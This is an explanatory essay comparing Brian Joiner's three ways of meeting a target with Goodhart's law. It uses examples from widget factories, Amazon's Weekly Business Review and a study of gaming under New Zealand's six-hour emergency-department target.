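# Joiner's three ways to meet a target, compared with Goodhart's law

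## What Joiner's list and Goodhart's law say, and where they came from

Joiner's list, named after the American statistician and consultant Brian Joiner, comes from the literature on quality management. It describes three ways people can respond to pressure to reach a number. They can improve the system that produces the number, distort that system, or distort the data. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is older and far better known, and it addresses the same kind of problem. Most people know it as a warning that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

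A measure, or metric, is a number recorded to show how well something is going. A target is a value of a measure that people are told to reach. Many measures are proxies, which stand in for a goal that is harder to observe. For example, a school that wants to educate children records their exam marks. Joiner's list and Goodhart's law both describe what happens when people are under pressure to improve such a number.

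### The three ways to meet a target

The wording that people usually quote is not Joiner's. It comes from *Understanding Variation*, a book by the statistician Donald Wheeler, and much of its recent readership found it through Cedric Chin, who writes about business and who quotes it in Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*. Wheeler's version is about people under pressure to meet a target value. Spelled out a little, their options are these:

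1. Improve the system: change the work so that it serves the goal better, and the measure rises as a result.
2. Distort the system: change the work so that the measure rises while the work serves the goal no better, or worse.
3. Distort the data: change what gets counted or recorded, and leave the work as it was.

Chin illustrates the list with a widget factory whose managers want 10,000 units a month. In a good month, the staff may distort the system by holding back the surplus and putting it towards the next month's quota. In a bad month, they may distort the data by taking finished widgets from the warehouse, unpacking them and loading them back onto the conveyor belt, so that the automatic counter at the end of the line counts them again.

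In an invented example, the line makes 10,400 widgets in March and 9,700 in April. If the staff hold back 400 in March and release 300 of them in April, the count is exactly 10,000 in both months. Production is no faster, and several hundred finished widgets sit idle when customers could have had them. Without that reserve, the staff can still reach 10,000 in April by sending 300 old widgets past the counter, but the warehouse then holds 300 fewer than the books show. Chin expects the shortage to be discovered at the end of the year and the plant manager to lose their job. Improving the system would mean finding and fixing whatever held the line to 9,700, such as a worn machine or late deliveries of parts.

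The two tricks look much alike on the factory floor, since both involve moving finished widgets. But a widget held back in March is still counted only once, though late, while a widget from the warehouse is counted twice, which makes the total false.

In *Distorting the System, Distorting the Data or Improving the System*, John Hunter gives the example of a software team measured on how long it takes to fix known bugs. The team can distort the system by halting new development and putting every programmer on bugs, or by patching each fault as narrowly as possible without looking for the cause. It can distort the data by starting the clock only when a user has filed a form that meets certain criteria, and stopping it when the developer declares the bug fixed. A user who still finds the bug has to file a new report, which restarts the clock from zero. None of this requires lying, which Hunter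 thinks is less common in data distortion than judgement calls and newly invented criteria.

Hunter also admits that some changes could be classed as either a distortion or an improvement. He sees little use in arguing over the close cases, because distortions often do fairly obvious harm to the wider system. But the close cases are a bigger problem than he suggests. If two teams stop new development for a month to fix bugs, both may see their bug-fixing times fall. That may be the right decision for a team whose product crashes every day, but it is probably wrong for a team with a sound product and impatient customers. Telling the cases apart requires a view of what the team is for, which Joiner's list doesn't provide.

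getAbstract's summary of Joiner's book *Fourth Generation Management* gives a definition that is closer to a test. It says that distorting the system means improving the measured result while making things that nobody measures worse. Those things may be hard to quantify, or they may belong to another department and so not appear in the manager's own report. An outsider looking at the software team could therefore ask who else is worse off because of the faster fixes, perhaps customers still waiting for a feature or whoever has to deal with the faults that come back. The test won't settle every case.

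### From Joiner to Wheeler and Hunter

Joiner taught at the University of Wisconsin, ran a consulting firm and helped create the statistical software Minitab, according to the biography in Business901's *The Wisdom of Brian Joiner* (2015). He was a protégé of W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician whose teaching on quality greatly influenced Japanese industry, and had known Deming since the 1960s.

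It is less certain when Joiner made the list. Wheeler, in a book generally dated to 1993, says Joiner came up with it "several years ago", and Chin guesses from this that the list goes back to the 1980s. A 1985 paper of Joiner's fits that guess, since it already attacks "management by results", the practice of telling staff what outcome to produce without telling them how. It compares fixing on the end result to wagging a dog's tail to keep the dog healthy. Backaitis and Rosen (1990) reprinted the paper in *Readings on Managing Organizational Quality* for managers in the US Navy and Defense Department. Joiner's own book on the subject, *Fourth Generation Management* (1994), apparently came out the year after Wheeler's.

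That book presents the list as part of a history of management. In the first generation the boss does the work personally, in the second the boss gives orders, and the third is management by results. According to the book, managers in complex organisations learn the three ways of getting better results under this third system. Real improvement looks like the worst of the three to the manager because it is difficult, expensive, slow and risky. The fourth generation, which Joiner proposes, focuses on the customer and on fixing systems.

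People who pass the list on seldom use the same words. Hunter, who recalls in Curious Cat Management Improvement Blog's *Remembering Brian Joiner* that he knew Joiner as a child in Madison, puts the two distortions first and improvement last. Mark Graban, a consultant who works with hospitals and manufacturers, writes "distort the numbers" in Lean Blog's *Why Red-Green Charts Mislead Leaders* (2014). Process Excellence Network uses "manipulate" instead of "distort". Even the phrasing in Joiner's book may not be entirely his, since he told Business901 that the content was his but that Sue Reynard had done much of the wording. The list people now repeat therefore comes more from Wheeler and Hunter than from any sentence that is certainly Joiner's.

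Wheeler describes the list as what people can do when someone presses them to hit a target. getAbstract and Process Excellence Network put it more broadly, as the "only three ways" to get better results or better numbers. Wheeler's version is the safest. The broader claim is too strong if taken literally, because a number can also improve by luck or because circumstances changed.

### Deming on numerical goals

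Deming made a closely related claim in *The New Economics*. He wrote that a numerical goal leads to "distortion and faking", which correspond roughly to Joiner's distorting the system and distorting the data. Deming adds to Joiner's list that both are especially likely when the system is not capable of meeting the goal. He also wrote that people will meet whatever quota they are given, and will not have to answer for the losses this causes elsewhere.

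Graban's article uses a small simulation to illustrate an incapable system. He imagines a workplace that records a weekly satisfaction score. Last year's average was 78, and management sets a target of 80, colouring each week green if the score beats the target and red if it does not. Graban drew the scores at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 4. The target is half a standard deviation above the mean, so a score should beat it about 31 per cent of the time. In Graban's run of 20 weeks, six scores beat the target.

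Since the scores are random, whether a week is green or red has nothing to do with how hard the staff worked. Graban's managers still congratulate the team after a green week and threaten it after a red one, and at one point they put a supervisor on a performance improvement plan. Graban calculates limits of about 65 and 90 from the data, and any week's score will fall between them unless the workplace changes. Staff who must show green every week can't do it by trying harder. Somebody has to change the workplace, for instance by removing the things that patients or employees complain about most. Otherwise staff are left with the kind of trick Graban mentions, such as keeping the survey from certain patients or coaxing people into giving high marks.

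Deming told managers to eliminate numerical goals and quotas and to put leadership in their place. Curious Cat's *Deming on Management* quotes him as calling a numerical goal without a method "nonsense". According to the Deming Institute's *The Futility of a Numerical Goal*, he thought the damage came from goals that others impose on people, rather than goals that people set for themselves. He seems to have made no exception for imposed goals that were chosen carefully. Joiner's list is milder, since it allows that people with a target may respond by improving the system. Chin builds his argument for the list on that possibility.

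### Goodhart's law in two wordings

Goodhart was thinking about central banks, as he explains in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short piece on a central-banking blog. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for an intermediate target they might be able to manage, and chose the quantity of money. That quantity can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to choose the definition that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation.

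By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock, a property boom and bust and a sharp rise in inflation could be expected to weaken them somewhat, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities that central banks had picked as targets. He repeats a line attributed to the governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said the pattern fitted "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

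Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line", and says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. That is a fair description of the evidence. A central bank that picks the best-behaved relationship on record will probably pick one that owes some of its record to luck, and that relationship would have looked worse afterwards even if nobody had tried to use it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, sets this possibility aside. He agrees that some regularities are spurious, but says the law is about genuine ones that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, if a central bank squeezes one kind of deposit, banks and their customers have a reason to shift money into another kind. The old link between that deposit and spending was real, and it held because they had not yet had a reason to shift.

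Economists had a more formal version of the idea in the Lucas critique, which says that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may fail under the new one. Goodhart thinks his law caught on partly because it was simpler. He also considers it somewhat more general, because it covers the authorities as well as the people they regulate. Officials who set a target want to claim success, so they may ignore manipulation that they notice. Wheeler's wording covers only the people under pressure to meet the target.

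The popular version of Goodhart's law came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) discusses the spread of audit in British universities, where national bodies were increasingly scrutinising teaching, research and administration. She restated the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The two sentences overlap but aren't equivalent. Goodhart's is about a relationship, in his case between money and incomes, that someone has observed in past data and now wants to use for control. Strathern's is about how good a single measure is as evidence once people have to reach a certain value of it. She says without qualification that the measure stops being good, whereas Goodhart says only that the regularity "will tend to" collapse. Her version also applies beyond economic policy, to any office, school or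 hospital with a performance indicator, which is surely why it spread so widely. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give the original wording in a footnote, note that people have since read it much more broadly, and distinguish several kinds of failure that now share the name.

The newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that Goodhart's law is about intermediate measures, the ones that stand between a policy and its aim. It treats the difficulty of accurately counting the thing someone actually cares about, such as smallpox cases, as a different problem. Goodhart's own account supports this reading, since he describes the monetary targets as an intermediate variable in pursuit of lower inflation. Strathern's wider wording blurs the distinction, because a smallpox count can also become a target, and a district officer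 who wants to report fewer cases can leave some out. On Joiner's list, that officer has distorted the data, whether or not the count was a proxy for anything else.

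## The case for Joiner's list: Cedric Chin's essays and Amazon's weekly review

Chin addresses Strathern's wording in the 2023 essay for Commoncog, accepting that Goodhart's law is true but comparing it to the saying that only death and taxes are certain. A manager who knows the law knows that targets go wrong, but not what to do about it. It also irritates Chin that when someone at work proposes measuring results, a colleague mumbles something about Goodhart's law and nobody offers an alternative. Chin thinks a company can't run without numbers and can't avoid numerical goals forever. Deming would have agreed that a company needs numbers, but not that it must eventually set numerical goals.

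Chin prefers Joiner's list because a manager can turn each item into something to do:

- make it difficult to distort the system;
- make it difficult to distort the data;
- give people the slack they need to improve the system.

Chin stresses the slack because preventing distortion is only half of the solution. A widget factory can lock its warehouse to stop anyone from sending old widgets past the counter again, but the line will make no more widgets than before.

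Chin offers these remedies to companies and says they probably won't work for broad social policy. He gives no reason in the essay, but a likely one is that a company's managers can change the work, the measure and the pay fairly quickly, while a central bank cannot redesign the banks and households whose behaviour determines the quantity of money. Chin therefore doesn't claim to solve the problem in monetary policy that gave Goodhart's law its name.

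### The target and the process

Two of Wheeler's terms explain why slack matters. He calls a target, budget or specification the Voice of the Customer, because it expresses what customers or managers want. He calls what the work actually delivers the Voice of the Process. According to Quality Magazine, the practical difference is whether people compare a result with the specification or with what past results would lead them to expect.

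Comparing a result with a target shows only how big the gap is. Wheeler argues that to close it, people must understand how the inputs to the work affect its output and be able to change those inputs. Otherwise they can't improve the system, and can only distort the system or the data. Chin contrasts such work with losing weight, where everyone knows that the inputs are food and exercise. A sales team told to close 100 deals in a quarter may split the target into 33 a month and still not know what produces a deal.

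The widget factory shows how this works with numbers. Suppose that management wants 10,000 widgets a month, and that the line's output over a year is 9,100, 9,400, 9,000, 9,300, 9,500, 9,200, 8,900, 9,300, 9,100, 9,400, 9,200 and 9,000. Against the target, that is twelve failures in a row, by between 500 and 1,100 widgets. To see what the line can do, a manager can draw a process behaviour chart, a time chart with calculated limits that separate routine variation from signs of real change. Wheeler, in *Good Limits From Bad Data (Part I)*, gives the method:

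1. Calculate the mean of the monthly figures, which is 9,200.
2. Find the difference between each month and the next, ignoring the sign. The eleven differences are 300, 400, 300, 200, 300, 300, 400, 200, 300, 200 and 200, and they average about 282.
3. Multiply that average by 2.66, which gives about 750, and add it to and subtract it from the mean. The limits are about 8,450 and 9,950.

Multiplying the average difference by 2.66 gives roughly three standard deviations of routine variation. All twelve months are well inside the limits, and the target of 10,000 is outside them. Unless somebody changes the line, there is little reason to expect a month of 10,000.

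Wheeler warns against calculating the limits from the standard deviation of all the figures. If the process changed partway through, the change inflates the standard deviation, and the wider limits then hide it. Differences between neighbouring values are affected much less. Wheeler works through 20 batch weights from a factory, with a mean of 934. His method gives limits of about 847 and 1,021, and the chart shows three signals of change. The standard deviation gives limits of 764 and 1,104, and the chart shows no signals.

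A point outside the limits is the strongest of three signals that Chin takes from Wheeler. The others are three out of four consecutive points nearer to a limit than to the centre line, and eight points in a row on the same side of it. If the factory replaced a worn machine, one month above 9,950 or eight straight months above 9,200 would be good evidence that output had really risen.

Twelve months of data is not much to base this on. Wheeler (2026), in *Hazardous Ideas About Charts for Individual Values*, likes to have at least 20 to 25 values, and with only twelve the upper limit could easily have come out a little above 10,000. The values must also be comparable, so a month with a two-week shutdown doesn't belong in the series. Given reasonable data, though, the method seems fairly robust. Wheeler tested it by dropping beads through a board he had modified to produce lopsided results.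 He drew ten charts of 25 values each, and only one of the 250 values fell outside the limits. When he then shifted the process by two standard deviations, 23 of the next 100 values fell outside, and every chart showed the shift.

The factory's figures also limit the tricks its staff can use. They can't hold back a surplus for a bad month, because no month produces one. They could count old widgets a second time, but at an average of 800 a month, the warehouse would be 9,600 short by the end of the year. Or they could sacrifice something that nobody measures. In a 2024 Hacker News discussion of the Commoncog essay, a commenter called thayne thought this was the most likely outcome, and suggested that the factory would ship defective widgets or put its workers' safety at risk. This counts as distorting the system on Joiner's list, and it does more harm than Chin's example of stockpiling.

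In Commoncog's *Becoming Data Driven, From First Principles*, Chin adds that people resort to distortion when they can't tell whether their changes work. A team changes how it vets sales leads, waits a few weeks and sees the chart go up and down as it always has. The team can't tell whether the change helped, so it learns nothing and tries another idea. If its leaders don't understand variation either and still demand better numbers, Chin asks what the team can do except distort the system or the data.

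One of Chin's examples closely resembles Graban's satisfaction scores. A computer service's response time routinely varies between 132 and 238 milliseconds, but the company has promised a maximum of 200. The company can raise the promised maximum above 238 or redesign the service so that its whole range falls below 200. In Commoncog's *Process Behaviour Charts*, Chin says that a predictable process is "already running the best it can". A stable process can still be a bad one, so this is true only in the sense that more effort within the same process won't help.

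Chin's explanation accounts for some distortion but surely not all of it. A plant manager may know exactly which machine to replace and still recount old widgets, because the new machine will take six months to arrive and the quota is due on Friday. Another Hacker News commenter on the Commoncog essay, deeviant, objected that people will always game a measure if their rewards depend on it, and accused Chin of conflating two uses of data, making decisions and evaluating staff. A chart helps mainly with decisions, though it can also expose some cheating. A recounted total of 10,000 would lie above the upper limit and give someone a reason to ask what had changed, but a manager whose bonus depends on the total may prefer not to ask.

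### Amazon's weekly review

Chin's main example of the remedies in practice is Amazon's Weekly Business Review. His account comes largely from Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, two former Amazon executives who wrote *Working Backwards*. They trace the review to the 2000 holiday season, when Amazon struggled to ship orders on time and sent office staff to work in its warehouses.

Commoncog's *The Amazon Weekly Business Review (WBR)* describes how Amazon's leaders go through 400 to 500 metrics in about an hour every Wednesday morning. Each metric has an owner. If the metric shows only routine variation, the owner says "nothing to see here", everyone looks at the graph for a second, and the meeting moves on. If something unusual has happened, the owner explains it or admits they don't know the cause yet. Amazon expects people to learn what routine variation looks like by looking at the same graphs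 every week, and doesn't use process behaviour charts in the review.

Amazon divides most of its metrics into two groups. Output metrics measure results that people cannot change directly, such as revenue. Controllable input metrics measure things that people can change and that seem to drive the outputs. According to Commoncog's *Amazon's Category Expansion*, input metrics typically track selection, price or convenience. The weekly review focuses on the inputs, and most of the company's top-level goals are inputs too, such as adding 500 products to the musical instruments section of the French site. Leaders expect teams to fully achieve only about three quarters of these goals. Missing one is therefore normal, which probably reduces the temptation to cheat.

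An input metric can still be the wrong one, as Amazon found when it expanded from books into other categories. It wanted a better selection of products, so it counted new detail pages, the web pages for individual items. Retail teams added thousands of pages and sometimes bought stock that few customers wanted. Sales did not rise, inventory became more expensive to hold, and slow-selling goods took up warehouse space that popular ones needed. Over many weekly meetings, the leaders revised the metric into one they called Fast Track In Stock.

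| Selection metric | What it still allowed |
|---|---|
| Number of detail pages | Pages for products that customers never looked at |
| Number of detail page views | Views of products that were out of stock |
| Percentage of page views where the product was in stock | Products in stock but not ready for fast delivery |
| Percentage of page views where the product was in stock and ready for two-day shipping (Fast Track In Stock) | Jeff Bezos worried that it was too narrow, but Amazon kept it |

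Chin treats the review as a way to give people slack to improve the system. The selection story is at least as good an example of making the system hard to distort, because each revision removed a way to raise the number without doing much for customers. It is also largely about choosing a better measure, which isn't on Joiner's list. Someone had to notice that sales had not changed, then work out what customers cared about.

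Another commenter in the Commoncog discussion, satisfice, objected that people under pressure to meet a target can also argue that the target or the metric is wrong, which isn't on Joiner's list. A different commenter dismissed this as a temporary stage before work resumes, but at Amazon it is closer to routine. By Chin's account, one of the most common questions in the review is whether a metric is the right input metric, and leaders drop metrics that stop affecting the outputs. A company that punished people for asking would probably have kept counting detail pages for longer.

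Two further practices protect the data. The finance department runs the meeting, certifies the figures, corrects misrepresentations and can investigate any metric. Bezos and his finance chiefs told it to have "no skin in the game" and to report what the data showed, whether business was going well or badly. Metric owners and finance staff must audit important metrics separately, by measuring the same thing another way or by checking the figures against customers' accounts. Bryar and Carr advise assuming that any metric will drift unless someone audits it regularly.

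Customer complaints can reveal problems that look trivial in the data. The customer service department sometimes reads complaints aloud at the review. In one case, a customer's card was declined when she tried to buy medicine for her child, because Amazon's software had repeatedly put temporary one-dollar holds on it. The bug looked like a rare exception, but an investigation found that it had caused other problems too.

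These checks work better against false data than against a bad metric. If finance staff had audited the number of detail pages, they would have found that the count was correct. The comparison with sales and inventory costs revealed the problem.

The newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* recommends almost the opposite of Amazon's approach. It argues that managers should specify the output and the resources, then let the unit decide how to do the work. It says people who worry about Goodhart's law are often micromanaging, and that staff subvert the measures to get around the interference. Amazon's count of detail pages gives the argument some support, since it was the kind of intermediate measure the post warns about. But the post goes too far when it says outputs and resources are not subject to the law. The widget quota was an output target, and the staff in Chin's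 example distorted both the system and the data to meet it.

All of this comes from practitioners describing one company, and nobody has run a controlled test of the method. Bryar and Carr now sell advice on it, and Chin worked for them in 2022, as Commoncog acknowledges. Amazon has succeeded for many reasons, and there is no otherwise identical company without the review to compare it with. Amazon's leaders also rely on judgement for some questions about which inputs drive which outputs, as Chin conceded when a reader on the Commoncog forum asked whether they decide this by feel. They can test a link by pushing an input for a few weeks, or easing off, and watching the output, but this is weak evidence of cause when hundreds of metrics are moving at once.

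### Whether the remedies are empty

A commenter called tqi made the sharpest complaint about Chin's essay in the same Commoncog discussion. tqi wrote that companies would already have made their systems and data difficult to distort if they knew how, and that telling them to do so is like telling a language learner to sound more fluent. Another commenter, abetusk, replied by listing what the essay recommends: an independent finance department, a regular meeting where the metrics can be changed, and many metrics instead of one.

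The reply is convincing about data. A company can immediately follow the advice to "let someone with no stake in the result do the counting, and check the count another way." This would have stopped the recounted widgets, since a monthly stock check would have shown that the warehouse was short long before the end of the year. It's fair to worry about the effort involved. A third commenter, skmurphy, thought the whole system demanded too much of small firms, and Chin admits that it took months to set up and months more to show results. But Chin's own small company reviews 47 metrics in under 15 minutes, and an independent count doesn't require the rest of Amazon's routine.

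The reply is only partly convincing about distortion of the system. Amazon's method is to watch the outputs, notice when an input has stopped mattering and change it. This limits how long the damage lasts but doesn't prevent it, and the company still has to know which outputs to watch. The method also hasn't kept Amazon from choosing bad metrics since. Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) reports that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard for AI use in 2026 because of "tokenmaxxing", which means using more AI just to raise one's usage figures. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that the company now tells engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and business results. Amazon had made much the same correction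 with the detail pages about two decades earlier.

The advice about slack is the least developed. Chin acknowledges that appearing before the company's leaders every week puts people under pressure. Bryar and Carr describe a large software group at Amazon whose reviews became hostile. People criticized each other over every anomaly, and some speakers seemed to prolong discussion so that the meeting would end before their own figures came up. Many of the group's metrics were not yet predictable, so the teams spent their time investigating blips and achieved little.

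When Amazon changed the metric, Bryar says, it did not punish the retail teams that had chased detail pages. But Chin also doesn't know how Amazon adjusted their performance evaluations, and guesses that long-term stock grants softened the effect on their pay. This gap in his account is serious for a company that wants to copy the review, because staff who expect to lose a bonus when a bad metric is corrected have a good reason to keep quiet about it.

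## The case for Goodhart's law: failures without cheating, and a test in New Zealand hospitals

Chin's complaint is a fair criticism of Strathern's one-sentence version of Goodhart's law, which gives a manager nothing to act on. Manheim and Garrabrant's longer version is harder to dismiss. They divide the failures known as Goodhart's law into four kinds, three of which can happen in an organisation where nobody cheats. Joiner's list leaves out those three because it covers only what people do under pressure to reach a number.

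Manheim and Garrabrant use the word regulator for whoever relies on a measure to pursue a goal, such as a government, a manager or an engineer. Their four kinds are:

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also means picking the luckiest ones. Height goes with skill at basketball, but as Manheim notes in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), the best players are unlikely to be the very tallest.
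- Extremal: the measure follows the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit is a poor guide to storm damage.
- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the link. Someone who builds many windmills in a windy area may slow the wind there.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

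Selecting on an imperfect measure is enough to cause regressional failure. In the simplest model, the regulator can't see the goal G, only a measure M that equals G plus random noise, and accepts every case where M is above some threshold. The accepted cases tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have positive noise, so their G is on average lower than their M. Manheim and Garrabrant say this happens with any measure that isn't exact.

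Extremal failure can come from a formula based on too little data, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. It can also happen when the formula was right but a different process takes over beyond some boundary. Causal failure can happen even if the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly. Suppose pupils who do well on one test usually do well on another. If a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills, their marks on both may rise, but a mark on one test will probably predict less about the other.

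Joiner's two distortions mostly belong to the adversarial kind, although many cases involve less malice than "adversarial" suggests. For example, the Amazon retail teams that added thousands of detail pages were doing what their managers had asked.

### How complete the list is

If the goal and the measure are on the same scale, any reported figure is the sum of three terms: the true value of what people care about, the gap between that value and a correctly recorded measure, and the recording error. Each of Joiner's three ways raises one of these terms. This breakdown does not come from any of these writers.

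In an invented example, a school reports an average exam mark of 70 and must reach 75. Its pupils' knowledge of the subject accounts for 66 of the 70 points, and their familiarity with the exam accounts for the other 4.

| What the school does | True value | Gap between goal and measure | Recording error | Reported mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 66 | 4 | 0 | 70 |
| Teaches better (improves the system) | 71 | 4 | 0 | 75 |
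| Drills past papers in lesson time (distorts the system) | 64 | 11 | 0 | 75 |
| Marks generously (distorts the data) | 66 | 4 | 5 | 75 |

The terms add up to the reported figure by definition, so any rise in the figure must appear in at least one of them. In that sense the list is complete. But a term can also rise without anyone trying to change it. The school might get an unusually able year group or an exam paper that happens to suit its pupils, or a clerk might add up the marks wrongly.

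Selection can mislead in the same way. Imagine that a ministry scores 100 clinics, and that each score is the clinic's true quality plus random error. The two are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. A clinic that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points above average in true quality, because half of its lead is probably luck. (In general, the expected share is the variance of true quality divided by the total variance. If the error had only a third of the variance of true quality, the clinic would be expected to be 3 points above.)

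When the ministry scores the clinics again, with fresh errors, those that were 4 above or below average will score about 2 above or below. If it gave the top clinics a prize and the bottom ones a target, it will look as if the prize made people lazy and the target worked. An official using Joiner's list will then ask which of the three things the staff at the bottom clinics did, when they may have done none of them. Chin can guard against this mistake with a process behaviour chart of each clinic's scores over time, which would show how much they routinely vary, but someone who knows only the list can't.

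The list also leaves out people who miss the target and take the consequences. Their reported figure doesn't rise, and neither does the figure for people who get the target lowered.

Sacrificing quality or safety that nobody measures counts as distorting the system on Joiner's list, but that makes the category very broad. It covers stockpiled widgets, dangerous machinery and unwanted stock. *Games People Play* (Lines, 2020) mentions another example, the "hello nurses" whom some British emergency departments hired only to greet patients within the prescribed time.

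Researchers on health care have made much finer distinctions than Joiner's. Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, reviewed 41 papers, analysed interviews with 147 people involved in cancer and kidney care in Ontario, and identified 48 unintended consequences of managing by measures, some of them good. At least four of the bad ones would count as distorting the system: neglecting what nobody measures, helping one part at the expense of the whole, sacrificing the long term, and changing behaviour to look better. Each calls for a different precaution. A factory should count returns if it is worried about defective widgets, and record injuries if it is worried about its workers. A manager told to "make it difficult to distort the system" therefore still has to work out what the staff are likely to sacrifice. Joiner's three categories are easier to remember in a meeting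 than a list of 48, though.

The people interviewed in Ontario complained most about problems such as the work of collecting and submitting data, measures that ignored differences between regions, and low morale. These aren't distortions, and they arise even when people report every figure honestly.

### What someone can do about Goodhart's law

Chin summarised the four kinds of failure in *The Four Flavors of Goodhart's Law* (2020), but dismissed the accompanying solutions as "too academic, too theoretical" in the later Commoncog essay. Manheim's 2023 paper, published some months after that essay, gives a fuller set of methods and the drawbacks of each.

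Secrecy is one defence against gaming, because people can't game a measure they don't know about. In exams, for example, pupils know the subject but not the questions, and examiners write new ones each year. Secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded and guess why. An employer can also announce several measures and set their weights at random, so that effort spent on gaming one of them may earn nothing. Staff may find this unfair, and random weights match the employer's real priorities less well than chosen ones. Another option is to choose the measure after the work is done, but then the employer has to resist picking one that justifies a decision already made. Manheim suggests leaving that choice to an uninvolved third party.

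Other methods are more ordinary. Before adopting a measure, managers can meet to imagine how people would game it. They can add human judgement, for instance by having programmers rate each other's work, which discourages fast but sloppy code but also leads to flattery. They can reward people for reaching a fixed level instead of for every extra unit, though this has its own dangers. When regulators capped the duty hours of airline crews, airlines began scheduling their crews as close to the cap as possible. Managers can also stop attaching rewards to the measure and use it to find out who needs help and who could mentor them.

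None of this is harder than reviewing 400 metrics every Wednesday, and Amazon already does some of it by using many measures and revising them often. Chin's charge is more convincing against secrecy and randomisation. Amazon's teams learn what drives sales by watching the same figures every week, which they couldn't do if the figures were hidden. Manheim accepts that secrecy is hard to maintain when people need repeated feedback, so secrecy probably suits examiners and inspectors better than managers. In the Commoncog discussion, a commenter called jjmarr joked about working somewhere that replaced its performance indicators every 90 days, as if they were passwords. Another reader called the idea "extremely cool", and jjmarr ended up rather liking it.

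A simple precaution against regressional failure is to measure the winners again before rewarding them. In the clinic example, a second round of scores would remove about half of the apparent lead.

Dan Davies argues against micromanagement in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, but concedes that hardly anyone can delegate to a unit they completely trust. He advises everyone else to use overlapping measures, replace them regularly, and treat a bad figure as a reason to investigate, not to punish. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies notes that a target needn't spoil a measure. A thermostat has a target temperature, and temperature is still a good measure of how warm the room is.

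### New Zealand's six-hour target

In 2009 the New Zealand government set hospitals a target of admitting, discharging or transferring 95 per cent of emergency department patients within six hours. The health ministry published each district's results every three months, and the minister put informal pressure on the chief executives of districts that did badly. This was fairly mild compared with England, where money and managers' careers had depended on a similar target.

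Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals that together handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits. They used 68 interviews with managers and clinicians, and data on patients' stays from 2007 to 2012. The interviewer never asked about gaming, so anyone who discussed it brought it up themselves.

They looked for three signs of gaming in the data. The first was the share of stays recorded as exactly 360 minutes among those of 360 to 369 minutes, which should be about 10 per cent. According to Lines, it ranged from 11 to 38 per cent after the target began. The second was a spike in admitted patients leaving in the last 15 minutes before the deadline. The spike is the percentage who left in those 15 minutes minus the average of the percentages for the 15 minutes before and the 15 minutes after. By 2012 it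 was about 4 points at three hospitals and over 8 at Hospital 1. The third sign was the share of patients recorded as staying 15 minutes or less.

| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Signs of gaming, 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Very high |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | Moderate |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | Moderate |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | Very high on two signs, moderate on the third |

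Part of the rise came from improving the system. Hospital 2 started early, setting its own six-hour target in 2008, and treated delays as a problem for the whole hospital. It opened a discharge ward for surgical patients, set up a unit to manage operations across the hospital, and grouped patients in wards to make better use of beds and staff. Tenbensel and colleagues think the target brought real benefits that patients would probably not have had without it. That counts against Deming's view that imposed numerical goals only do harm. It is less clear whether patients became healthier. *Policy Spotlight Effects on Critical Time-Sensitive Diseases*, a study of emergency care in Taiwan, cites research that found shorter stays in New Zealand but no significant improvement in outcomes for heart attacks, septic shock and appendicitis.

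Short-stay units are harder to classify. Staff there keep patients under observation without admitting them to a ward, and a patient who moves to one no longer counts towards the target. Some patients need that observation, but others were moved because their six hours were nearly up. One member of staff at Hospital 1 called its assessment unit a "dumping ground". No surgical registrar worked there overnight, so a surgical patient who arrived at the hospital at 10 p.m. might wait in the emergency department until almost 4 a.m. and then move to the assessment unit. The move brought the patient no nearer to seeing a surgeon, so it distorted the system.

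When family doctors referred patients, Hospital 4 also sent them straight to its short-stay unit. This was reasonable care, but the hospital recorded them as emergency visits, which distorted the data because emergency staff never looked after them. In 2012 about 24 per cent of its emergency patients had recorded stays of under 15 minutes. Tenbensel and colleagues say the practice made the target significantly easier to reach, but the effect looks modest. If the share was the same in the last quarter of 2012, leaving out all of these short stays would lower the hospital's result from 97.8 to about 97.1 per cent.

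Staff at all four hospitals described stopping the clock, which means recording patients as gone while they were still in the department. Li and Evans class this as gaming of behaviour, but on Joiner's list it is distortion of the data, because the patient's care doesn't change. It can still be dangerous. One staff member at Hospital 2 thought it unsafe to scan people out early, and another at Hospital 3 objected that the department needed to know who was there.

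### Why gaming grew, and what checks could do

Tenbensel and colleagues conclude that the real improvements came in the first 18 months and that gaming intensified afterwards. In *Beyond Targets*, a reply to the study, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) call this "gilding the lily". The pattern is less clear at Hospital 4, where results stayed low until early 2011, when it opened a larger emergency department and a short-stay unit together. Its real gains and its gaming therefore came at about the same time, and nobody can say exactly how much of its 42-point rise was due to each.

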